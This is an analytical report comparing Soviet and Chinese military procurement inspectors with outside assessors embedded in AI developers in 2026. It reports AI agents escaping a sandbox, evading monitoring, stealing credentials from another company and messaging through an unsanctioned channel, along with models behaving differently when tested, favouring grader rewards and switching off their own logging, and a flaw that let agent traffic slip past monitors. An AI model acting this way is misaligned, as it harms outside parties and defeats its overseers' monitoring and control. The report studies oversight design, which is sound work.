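On July 26, 2023, the Equipment Development Department asked the public to report procurement violations since 2017, including favoritism and collusion, according to AFP's *Chinese military dept launches procurement corruption probe* (2023). Li Shangfu, who had become the department's director in 2017, was defense minister when it made the appeal. He disappeared from public view the next month and lost his post in October.

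On May 7, 2026, a military court sentenced Li to death with a two-year reprieve for taking and offering bribes. It gave the same sentence to Wei Fenghe, another former defense minister and a former commander of the Rocket Force, for taking bribes (Xinhua, *Two former Chinese defense ministers handed death sentence with reprieve for graft*, 2026). In September the party expelled Zhang Youxia, who had been the Equipment Development Department's first director, with Li as his successor, and had risen to vice chairman of the Central Military Commission. The official charges were disloyalty, corruption and dereliction of duty (The Straits Times, *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption*, 2026).

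The purge has also reached the industry and its civilian regulator. Radio Free Asia's *五中全会公布处分大批军工领导* (2026) reports that a party plenum in October 2026 listed 34 disciplinary cases, of which sixteen involved the military and another four involved leaders of nuclear, space and other defense firms. In August 2026 a court sentenced Zhang Jianhua, a former deputy head of the regulator, to ten years for taking more than 55 million yuan in bribes between 2008 and 2025, according to AsiaOne's *China sentences former defence industry regulator to 10 years for graft* (2026).

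Party investigators had spent two months at that regulator in the spring of 2016. Cheung writes that they gave it 100 corrective measures, but only two officials faced party discipline. Another 14 received verbal warnings, ten received critical letters, and three had to change jobs. If Zhang Jianhua already worked there, as seems likely, the investigators either missed him or let him off lightly.

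These cases are strong evidence of bribery near the top of the organizations that buy and regulate weapons, but much weaker evidence about the quality of the weapons. Xinhua's account of the verdicts on Li and Wei mentions neither a defective weapon nor an inspector. Officials also accused Li of "severely contaminating the military's equipment sector", as quoted in RNA Media's *China Releases ‘Professional Ethics’, Tightens Military Procurement Rules As Anti-Corruption Purge Deepens* (2025). That could equally mean that he let bad equipment through or that he sold contracts.

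Gunnell thinks bribes in the PLA mostly buy promotions or favors in procurement. A manufacturer that wanted a large contract, or approval for equipment that was behind schedule, would bribe a senior officer in the Equipment Development Department. Gunnell presents this as a theoretical possibility, though, and Li's conviction for offering bribes fits buying promotions at least as well.

Analysts also disagree about why these officials fell. Gunnell argues that the bribery verdicts weaken the theory that Xi is merely removing rivals, while Liao and Arostegui see the anticorruption campaigns as more political. Both could be right, because a leader who knows of many corrupt generals can choose which to prosecute. The prosecutions would then be unreliable evidence of where corruption is worst.

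### Claims of faulty missiles

The best-known claims about defective weapons come from unnamed sources. In January 2024 Bloomberg cited people familiar with American intelligence assessments, who said that corruption had left some Chinese missiles filled with water instead of fuel and some silos with lids that did not work properly. The official charges against Li, Wei and Zhang Youxia contain no such details. Arms Control Today's *Chinese Military Purge Said to Show Corruption, Weakness* discussed the consequences only "if there are flaws" of the kind Bloomberg described.

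The American assessments may be right, but outsiders cannot check them. Even if they are right, a factory representative may not have been at fault. Water can replace fuel only in a liquid-fueled missile, and crews normally fuel such missiles after the factory delivers them. The silo lids are closer to a representative's work, since somebody had to accept them. But the fault could also have arisen during silo construction, which is a separate and notoriously corrupt business in the PLA.

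It would also be a mistake to judge the whole force by a few bad missiles. Panella (2024), in *The 'crown jewel' of the Chinese military*, warns that the United States cannot safely assume that all of the missiles are defective.

### Whether representatives caught the fraud, missed it or joined in

It is unclear from the public record what military representatives did while their superiors were taking bribes. The most detailed procurement cases involve other people. In late August and early September 2025, the Rocket Force banned 116 suppliers and 74 experts who evaluated bids, after an investigation found collusive bidding, forgery and errors going back to 2016 (Alcott Wei, in *China's rocket force bans nearly 200 suppliers, evaluators after corruption investigation*).

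Military representatives mainly inspect work rather than evaluate bids, but they also help decide which companies may bid for equipment, so they may have handled some of the forged documents. Many of the purchases may have been more ordinary than equipment. When the PLA again appealed for tips about the Rocket Force in August 2026, it asked about supplies, services, construction and medical goods, according to the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN's *中共火箭軍再成反腐箭靶* (2026).

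Corrupt superiors may have overruled representatives who found defects. Under the 2006 rules, disputes over rejected batches go to the regional bureau or the equipment authority above it. Representatives may also have had no defects to find, if the bribes bought contracts or higher prices for sound weapons. Or the representatives may have taken money themselves. Gunnell, writing mainly about generals, finds that the public learns the verdict in only about 15 percent of official corruption cases. A court could easily have jailed a representative at one factory without outsiders hearing of it. Historians could study such cases in the Soviet Union only after gaining access to the party auditors' files.

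Xi may not trust what senior officers tell him about equipment. At the annual meeting with military legislators in March 2025, most of the speakers were front-line staff, including a Rocket Force sergeant and the commander of an air force unit that tests new weapons. In 2019 all the speakers had been high-ranking officials. China Brief's *Xi Struggles to Keep Military Construction Reform on Course at Two Sessions* (2025) suggests, explicitly as speculation, that he was trying to get around biased or incomplete reports from senior officers. None of the six speakers it lists was there as a military representative, although the PLA stations representatives in factories to report on equipment.

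The investigators are not independent of the military either. Gunnell notes that military prosecutors and courts answer to a body under the Central Military Commission, which also oversees the equipment departments. Lim (2025), in *プリンシパル・エージェント問題は解決されたか*, argues that Xi's reforms did much to correct the party's excessive delegation of power to the military but very little to address the lack of outside monitoring. Lim attributes this to Xi's wish for more personal control.

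Military leaders' warnings have changed little. In January 2014 General Xu Qiliang, who led the PLA's anticorruption work, called for "better oversight" of weapons research, production and procurement, and of construction. In November 2026 Zhang Shengmin, now a vice chairman of the commission, similarly called for oversight of major equipment research and construction projects, according to China Daily's *Senior official calls for tougher oversight to root out corruption* (2026).

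### Better weapons from the same system

Chinese weapons nevertheless improved greatly over these years. Until the mid-2000s the country's naval shipyards relied heavily on foreign technology, most of it Russian. From about 2010 they built surface warships to wholly Chinese designs, mostly with Chinese weapons and sensors. Cheung quotes the US Office of Naval Intelligence, which judged the planned Type 055 cruiser "comparable in many respects to the most modern Western warships". Liao and Arostegui also count hypersonic glide vehicles and swarms of unmanned craft as successes. China's arms exports almost doubled in the five years to 2016, and 37 countries bought Chinese weapons, though low prices and politics may have mattered to them as much as quality.

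This progress is a good reason to doubt that the 2011 diagnosis fits every factory. Some representatives may have been much better than average, and Puska and colleagues mention a few who found and corrected major manufacturing faults. But weapons can also improve for reasons that have little to do with inspection, as they did at Soviet tank factory no. 183. The Chinese arms industry had rapidly growing budgets, imported technology and close attention from the country's leaders. The combined profits of its ten big corporations rose from 15 billion yuan in 2004 to 120 billion in 2015.

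Most of the evidence of progress also concerns design, which factory inspection does not cover. A modern destroyer with some careless welds may still be far better than a well-built old one. If corruption mainly raised the price of weapons, it may not have affected their quality at all. Progress has been uneven, too. Liao and Arostegui blame the slow development of better engines for the J-20 stealth fighter on the state corporations' dominance and the pressure to do without foreign technology.

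The purges could help or hurt inspection. Xiao Liang, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, expects tighter control of procurement, some delays and higher costs, but also expects modernization to continue, according to *China's military firms struggle as corruption purge bites*. Representatives may find it easier to refuse bad goods if their superiors are afraid of being caught taking bribes. But they may also become afraid to sign for anything, a complaint Soviet auditors made about an inspector at an aircraft factory in 1940.

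China has not fought a major war since 1979. Its newest ships and missiles have passed their tests and performed in exercises, but the PLA has not used most of them in combat. In combat, Soviet troops discovered many of the defects that their inspectors had missed or let through.

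## Outside assessors inside AI developers in 2026

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI developer, usually in its offices, with access to its internal systems, staff and documents. The assessor might try to get harmful behavior past the developer's monitoring software, or ask the engineers who built a safeguard where they think it is weak. Soviet and Chinese military representatives worked for the state that was buying the weapons, whereas the assessors who began working inside American AI companies in 2026 came from private research groups and firms, at the companies' invitation.

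### Why testing finished models was too little

Before 2026, outsiders mostly tested models from a distance, shortly before release. OpenAI had given outside groups early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. Outside groups tested GPT-5's hacking ability and tendency to deceive, among other things.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, describes three weaknesses of this method in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). First, developers use a model internally long before they release it, and it could do serious damage in that time, for instance by tampering with its successor. Second, much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and a tester with access only to the model can't check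 those procedures. Third, a model may recognize a test and behave differently.

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 illustrated the first two points. During internal testing, models escaped their closed environment, evaded the company's monitoring and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Apollo argues that no test of a final model could have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

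An embedded assessor would not necessarily have caught it. The best evidence that one might have comes from a small trial that March. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first embedded assessment of a leading developer's internal systems. The assessor found several previously unknown weaknesses. In one, changing a single setting made the system mislabel an agent's traffic, so the monitors were much less likely to look at it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

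METR also tried an intermediate arrangement. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies shared their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote each company a private report, and the company decided which non-public facts the public report could include.

After the Hugging Face incident, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. They obtained fuller records after asking for them, but even on site they did not have an employee's access. They could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. The material was so extensive that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

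### The promises of September 2026

In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded assessors. He considered them key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. On September 12 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also promised to give outside assessors employee-like access. Charnock and colleagues add that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signaled general support, which committed them to much less.

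Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. As Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes it, this promise was looser than Altman's. A company could keep it without giving anyone an employee's access.

On September 18, more than 100 people who might do the assessing, or study it, called for firmer terms by signing the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted assessing organizations not to be owned or governed by AI companies, have other significant business with them, or accept payment that depended on their findings. They also asked for protection from retaliatory lawsuits, funding that would continue after an unflattering report, and the same access as a company's own highly privileged employees, including private conversations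 with staff. The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They also included the head of Transluce, a nonprofit that OpenAI would admit two months later, so some signatories were proposing the terms of their own work.

OpenAI published its own list of four areas for assessors to test and seven principles for them to follow. One principle gives the company time to fix the problems assessors find before they publish them (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, September 22, 2026). A delay is reasonable if a finding would show attackers how to get in, but it is harder to justify if the finding is, say, that a safety team ignores its own alerts.

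### GovAI's seven questions

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI governance research institute GovAI, wrote the most detailed plan for such assessments. They identify seven questions that a developer and its assessors need to settle in advance.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What can assessors examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; limits on what agents can do; whether models behave as intended | All three at a minimum |
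| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the access of comparable employees |
| How long do they stay? | Fixed period, flexible period, continuously | Continuously |
| When do they assess? | When the developer chooses, periodically, after events, unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Access, information security, independence, legal protection | Agree on all four beforehand |
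| What does the public learn? | Nothing, that a review took place, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least quarterly |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody formally, a senior safety employee, the board or a similar body, a government | The senior employee, then the board; eventually a government if both fail |

The paper calls for continuous assessment because developers keep retraining their models, connecting them to new tools and giving them new permissions, so a monitor that worked in March may miss something in June. An assessor who stays can also check whether a promised repair worked. The paper accepts periodic visits as a stopgap where continuous assessment isn't yet feasible.

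The developer would see each report before publication and could remove sensitive information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavorable. The assessor would tell readers whether the cuts affected the conclusions. If the developer refused a request for information, it would have to tell the assessor why. It would also publish a list of the recommendations it planned to adopt and report on its progress.

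The paper acknowledges the companies' concern that an assessor in the building may overhear trade secrets unrelated to the assessment. One remedy is a waiting period before assessors can join a competitor. Certain senior bank examiners in the United States, for example, must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues point out that, under strict enough rules, an assessor could be less of a risk than the developer's own engineers, who may be free to go straight to a rival. Qualified assessors are also scarce, and those who move into a developer's offices have less time for other research and testing.

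Charnock and colleagues mention, but don't recommend, an exit clause that the two sides could agree on to manage the risk to the developer's reputation. It would let the developer withdraw before the assessors publish. Such a clause would undo much of the paper's other advice, because a developer would be most tempted to use it when the findings were worst.

### What OpenAI's four assessors may see

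Anthropic acted first, announcing on October 15 that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models had broken into.

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Depending on the task, they would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). These resources include source code, training data, monitoring systems, talks with researchers, and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training).

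Apollo has the largest assignment for which the length and staffing are public. Six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months under what Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access". They will test four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behavior.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
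- If a model reasoned about doing it, OpenAI would be able to tell.

In the first stage, OpenAI will give Apollo selected released and unreleased models, the relevant training data, and records of behavior that its monitors flagged. Apollo will also be able to talk to researchers who can explain the material.

METR will examine OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. It will look for misbehavior that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. In this phase METR can examine only that run, but it can set its own priorities within the agreed access. They have also provisionally agreed on a further test of OpenAI's monitoring.

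Transluce will have six weeks, starting in early December, to judge the quality of OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behavior. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any of the four agreements. Its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one unreleased one, and can read their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve each staff member and can screen for security problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies equipment and workspace. Soviet military representatives could refuse a tank, but the announcement lists no power for Transluce to delay a model it thinks unsafe.

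Goodfire's role, by contrast, is closer to consulting than to inspection. It will analyze the internal workings of models mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the results to improve safety, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

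### Redactions and what employees say

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from Apollo's two public reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions. It may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can tell readers how any cuts affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Transluce has similar rights and will also report which requests for access OpenAI declined.

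Transluce also agreed not to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction may matter more, because risks from internal use were a large part of the case for embedding assessors. If Transluce found that an unreleased model was deceiving OpenAI's staff, it could not tell the public. The unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management will read those results.

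Apollo also cannot publish information from its conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or other proof, such as the monitor's logs, before publishing this. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions.

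Such a rule makes sense because an engineer's passing remark may be wrong. But it lets the company decide whether to confirm the testimony most likely to embarrass it, and some of that testimony will have no logs to back it up.

A second rule may prevent some of these conversations. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), assessors approached by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Charnock and colleagues had noted that employees might tell an on-site assessor about concerns they had not raised with management. Such employees are unlikely to come forward if management hears about it first.

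### Whether this is employee-level access

Transluce, one of the outside assessors, states that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access, as OpenAI's critics also say.

Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak may not be impartial, since OpenAI had recently fired him and two other safety employees, but few people knew better what outside investigators need.

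Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because nobody forced OpenAI to sign them, but says they don't fulfill Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the pledge.

Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, replied that the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". A spokesperson told NPR that there were no standards yet for embedded assessment and that OpenAI expected to deepen these relationships. The spokesperson also said that assessors could ask to speak to employees not yet on the approved list. Transluce confirms that it and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, though they have not settled the details.

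The point about standards is only partly right. There may be no settled industry standard, but by November OpenAI could have consulted both the open letter and the GovAI paper. OpenAI's stronger defense is that assessors can answer some questions without an employee's access. METR can search one training run for misbehavior without reading anyone's messages, but an assessor who wanted to know whether managers had dismissed a warning would probably need to read them.

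### How independent the assessors are

Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluation groups too close to the leading companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR, which now assesses Anthropic.

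METR says that it takes no money from the leading AI developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. People in the field add that the field has always been small, and that former employees of these companies are well suited to judging their models. Both replies are fair, but the first covers only money. Assessors may also go easy on former colleagues, or on a company that can choose not to invite them back. OpenAI's protocols do provide for conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods.

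Some evidence suggests that METR is willing to publish uncomfortable findings. In November it reported on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up the development of new models, and NPR says the report alarmed people in the field.

### What governments do

All the assessors that Anthropic and OpenAI named in their autumn announcements come from private organizations. Government inspectors work on site in several other industries, and Charnock and colleagues cite the American laws on nuclear plants, banks and meat production. The AI rules they describe rely more on private reviewers and developers' own reports. Illinois requires large developers to hire a third party for a yearly audit. California requires developers to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use and send the summaries to its emergency services office, normally every three months. Signatories to the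 European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to having qualified outsiders evaluate their models.

In September the White House wanted the industry to find ways to police itself. An official told Curi that the companies had the most expertise, had not agreed on what they wanted, and could slow down their own models if they thought the situation was that dire. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, objected that disclosure depended on the companies' goodwill, which he did not think was enough.

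Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. Because the inspectors would be competitors, they would have little reason to overlook a fault, but they would also have a strong incentive to copy what they saw. Curi mentions some people who thought the idea was unlikely to succeed because the companies compete so fiercely.

The US government has its own specialists at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. In November 2026 the Associated Press, citing unnamed sources, reported that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The request had raised concerns about the center's independence, according to the story (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026).

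A White House that wants to understand a dangerous model has good reason to ask the government's own experts, and such a request need not change their findings. But an informal channel leaves fewer records than a formal one, so outsiders would find it harder to learn whether anyone had asked the staff to soften a conclusion. The staff would also know that their findings were going to an administration that preferred to let the companies police themselves.

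## Whether customer inspectors could oversee a state AI program

OpenAI's outside assessors have access because the company agreed to it, and the company can decide not to invite them back. A government that ran, owned or commissioned its own AI program could by law station inspectors among the developers, give them access to the records and let them stop the work.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers a case in which the US government brings the development of AGI (AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task) into one project under its direct control. She takes no position on whether this is likely or desirable. The comparisons below with Soviet and Chinese inspectors are this report's inferences from the history, not claims made by her or the other writers on AI oversight.

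### The case for inspectors with legal powers

On paper, Soviet military representatives had much stronger powers in 1939 than OpenAI has given its assessors.

| | Military representative, 1939 statute | Assessors at OpenAI, 2026 agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Whole factory, day or night | On site for a fixed period, such as six weeks for Transluce |
| Documents | Everything on technology, production and preparations for war | Agreed material; OpenAI decides on Transluce's requests for more |
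| Stopping work | Could halt acceptance and, if necessary, production | No such power in Transluce's published terms |
| Pay | From the defense ministry only | Transluce takes none; OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Disputes | Managers could appeal to higher authorities | Transluce goes to its OpenAI contact, then to executives and a board committee |
| Readers of the findings | The purchasing administration | The public, after redactions; the board committee sees Transluce's full report |

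The assessors have the advantage in the last row, because they can publish. In most other respects the representative was better placed. He did not have to ask the factory for each document, or persuade the director that a defect was serious before acting on it.

Wills argues in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* for giving public officials a similar combination of information and power. The law would forbid companies from training very large models without submitting to supervision. Supervisors could read internal documents, sit in on meetings, delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a license. They would also learn about models that a company uses only internally, on which Transluce has agreed not to publish results.

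There is some evidence that enforcement matters. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examined seven sets of American security rules, including those for nuclear plants, chemical plants and health care. It found that the rules work less well when the overseer lacks authority or skill, the requirements or checks are poor, or enforcement is weak. Its strictest proposal for AI would let the government suspend a developer's operations.

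Both works are about private companies. A government should have more control over its own program, which is unlikely to sue it or move abroad. Inspectors who work for the agency that will use the system also have a reason to look for faults, because their colleagues will have to rely on it.

For this to make a state AI program safer, five things have to be true:

1. There is a specification to inspect against.
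2. What inspectors see before the system enters service shows how it will behave afterward.
3. The customer suffers from defects and so wants to find them.
4. A refusal holds even when leaders badly want the system.
5. The inspector's report reaches someone who can act on it and does not answer for the same deadline.

This list is reconstructed from the Soviet record. In 1940, a military representative scrapped more than a tenth of the shell cases that the factory's own inspectors had passed. This case met the first three conditions well, because the representative had a drawing to measure against, a shell case that measured correctly would probably fit the gun, and the army's gunners would suffer if it did not.

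### What the inspector would measure

Developers choose an AI model's data, training method and rewards, but training sets the billions of numbers that make up the model. An inspector therefore has no blueprint to check those numbers against.

Hastings-Woodhouse looked for existing standards that specified which capabilities a state project's staff must report and which tests would reveal them, and in September 2025 she found none that was good enough. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, had required companies to disclose the results of safety tests but had not required any particular test. The companies' own frameworks were often vague. xAI's, for example, named the tests the company would use but not the scores that would trigger a response.

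Soviet inspectors also sometimes lacked proper documents. Markevich and Harrison report that at a meeting in April 1937, a naval officer warned that his colleagues often accepted ships without the necessary technical papers. A shipyard worker complained that weak naval staff set the wrong requirements, and that ships waited while the two sides squabbled. A navy representative answered that exhaustive trials were essential. It is hard to say who was right about any given ship, and it would have been hard even then without agreed requirements.

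A contract could avoid this problem by specifying the safeguards instead of the model. It could require the developer to record every action of the AI agents it uses internally, and to run monitoring software that catches at least 95% of the violations inspectors plant. An inspector could check both requirements almost as objectively as the width of a gun barrel. Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes formal checkpoints at which developers must make the case that the next stage is safe. The inspector could then refuse approval because the case was incomplete, without having to prove that the model was dangerous.

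Wills goes further and treats the lack of settled rules as a reason for supervision, since supervisors can change what they ask for as they learn. He accepts that this much discretion can lead to arbitrary or biased decisions. The Soviet record suggests that it also makes refusals easier to overrule, because they rest on judgment instead of measurement. Soviet managers called representatives "formalists" even when the representatives had blueprints to point to.

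Who writes the specification also matters. A military customer would probably set out in detail what a system must achieve, such as finding nine out of ten flaws in a test network, but might be much vaguer about what it must never do. A Soviet representative could not refuse a tank for having a short-lived engine if the specification allowed it, and an AI inspector likewise could not refuse a system for failing a safety requirement that nobody had written down.

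This condition can be met for logs, monitors and permissions, but inspectors do not yet have much of a standard for judging what a model is disposed to do when nobody is checking.

### Whether tests show how a model will behave

A Soviet inspector who fired ten shells from a batch could assume that the rest were similar, unless the factory had cheated. The inspector's presence could not make the shells perform better.

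An AI model might behave differently when it is being inspected. Apollo Research reports that its earlier work with OpenAI showed how models' awareness of tests and oversight affects their behavior. The joint work also found that, as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly prioritize what the grader seems to reward over the user's instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders. If an inspector's tests became part of training, the model might therefore learn to please inspectors.

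Adding tests helps an inspector much less if the model can recognize most of them. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in one of every 100 real tasks. If it treats tests exactly like real work, an inspector who runs 300 tests has about a 5 percent chance of seeing no misbehavior. If it recognizes nine tests out of ten and always behaves well in those, it will misbehave in only one test per 1,000 on average, and the chance that all 300 look clean rises to about 74 percent. The inspector would need about 3,000 tests to bring it back down to 5 percent.

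An inspector stationed inside the program could rely less on tests and more on records of real work. This is the best argument for having inspectors on site, and the 2026 assessors already read some of these records. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, METR will sample transcripts and monitoring records, but only from one training run. A state inspector with the access Soviet military representatives had in 1939 could read the records of every run.

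The attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026 suggests that such records can hold warnings. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI, roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned channel. That count implies that at least some record survived. An inspector might still not have noticed in time, since even the outside investigators who came later could not read all the material themselves.

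The right to refuse a finished product would also give an AI inspector less protection than it gave a military representative. A tank that failed its test did no harm sitting in the factory yard, but a refused model could still do damage while its developers use it for their own research, or someone could steal it, as Hastings-Woodhouse points out. An AI inspector would therefore need to use the representative's other power, to stop production, much earlier and more often than the representative did.

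### Whether the customer is the one who suffers

Harrison and Simonov observe that the Soviet steel and textile ministries could measure success in tons or meters, but national security had no such simple measure. The defense ministry wanted many weapons, but only ones that would work. A military agency buying an AI system would likewise want one that obeys orders and does not fail in a crisis.

Its interest in other people's safety is weaker. Not For Private Gain reports that in the Hugging Face case, about 700 agents joined an attack in which they ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole its credentials and copied private code. Agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. The agents therefore harmed OpenAI as well as an outside company that had no say in the test.

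Suppose an agency gains 20 units from using a system early. The system's expected harm is 100 units, of which the agency will bear 10. The agency comes out 10 ahead and should want the system, although everyone together loses 80. The agency's inspector might measure the risk perfectly and still recommend acceptance, because the inspector's job is to protect the agency. Harm from AI could fall on foreign civilians, on companies whose networks the system passes through, or on citizens whom the agency bought the system to watch.

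The strongest answer is that the worst outcomes would also harm the customer. If a military lost control of a powerful system, its own networks and weapons would probably be among the first things at risk, so its officers have good reason to look for signs of it. This argument is persuasive for loss of control, provided the officers believe it can happen, but it gives them little reason to look for harms that fall only on people outside the agency. To cover those harms, someone has to write other people's interests into the specification and employ an inspector who is responsible for protecting them.

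Oversight faces a further difficulty when the military runs the program itself. Markevich and Harrison mention a vehicle repair factory, owned by the Soviet defense ministry, that reported unfinished work as complete. The ministry's vehicle administration knew about the factory's shortfalls and poor management but did nothing. This is one case, and it concerns output more than quality, but it suggests that a customer who owns the producer can have as much reason as any factory director to hide a failure.

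The Soviet army never got the share of control over the arms factories that it wanted in 1927, so its representatives were at least inspecting another organization's work. A government that commissions an AI system from a separate developer keeps that separation. If it moves the developers into the defense ministry, the inspector and the program head may have the same boss.

### Whether a refusal would hold in a race

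Hastings-Woodhouse thinks an American project would probably aim to reach AGI before the country's adversaries do. She notes that a congressional advisory commission called for a program like the Manhattan Project in 2024. People in such a race would worry about every week of delay, much as the Soviet leadership did in wartime.

A refusal could be even harder to sustain for AI than it was for tanks. An army that refused 20 tanks out of 100 still had 80, so a representative could be moderately strict for years. A state AI program might have only one leading model at a time, and refusing it would leave the customer with nothing new. An inspector who could only accept or refuse the whole model would probably refuse it only in an emergency.

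Smaller refusals would help. An inspector could let a model run inside a closed network without internet access, or let it write code but not install it. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan would require a board to approve each expansion of a system's permissions as well as the training of new models. The customer would get some use from the model while the inspector waited for evidence, just as the Soviet army got the sound tanks while the factory repaired the others.

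AI inspectors might find it easier in one respect to refuse a defective product. A badly finished rifle was usually better than no rifle, but a model that might sabotage its owner's networks could be worse than no model, and a loyal officer who believed this would refuse it. But the evidence would rarely be that clear. An inspector who thought there was a 5 percent chance of sabotage might face a commander who was certain about the deadline.

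Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the project define in advance the level of risk at which work must stop, and that both technical staff and leaders be able to call an emergency pause. A separate division would follow the progress of rival countries. That division could help an inspector, because leaders who know they are a year ahead have less reason to panic than leaders who are guessing. If the rival is close behind, though, the same information makes a pause harder to defend.

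Rules set in advance can also be relaxed by the people who set them. In 1942 the Soviet authorities cut test drives to one new tank in ten, so a representative who accepted the other nine without a test drive was following the rules. A limit written into law would be harder to relax quietly than an internal instruction, which is a reason for the legislature to set at least the most important limits.

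Governments can also use their purchasing power to influence private developers. Mitch and colleagues describe a system in which companies would need authorization to sell AI to federal agencies and could lose it if their security was poor. This is close to a military representative's power to refuse goods. They warn that overly strict standards could discourage developers from taking part, and Soviet factories did sometimes turn down army orders. A state program could not refuse its own government, but the government would have no other supplier if it had closed or absorbed the alternatives.

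### One finding, four possible readers

Suppose a defense ministry has commissioned a system to find and repair flaws in military networks, and expects it on June 1. In early May, an inspector reads the records of 400 tasks the system has done inside the program. In three of them, agents switched off their own logging, and the program's monitors noticed only one of the three. The inspector wants to stop training for six weeks to find out why, which would move delivery to mid-July. Intelligence officials believe a rival state is about two months behind.

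If the inspector reports to the program head, the response could come within the hour, because the head understands the system and has the authority to stop the run. But she has also promised the system for June 1, and she can transfer the inspector, who would be in the same position as the OTK chiefs in Soviet factories. She might have the engineers repair the logging and carry on. That could be the right decision, since three odd tasks in 400 may come from a badly worded instruction, but nobody outside the program would know she had made it.

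Reporting to the military customer gets the inspector's findings outside the program. The purchasing command pays the inspector, so the program head cannot dismiss or silence them. But the command has its own plans for June, and it might accept the system on a written promise of repairs, as the Soviet air force did with aircraft from factory no. 39. It would be better to report to the officers who will run the system on their own networks, because they will have to deal with agents that turn off their logs. A modern customer could give the operating unit a veto over the system, which Soviet pilots did not have over their aircraft.

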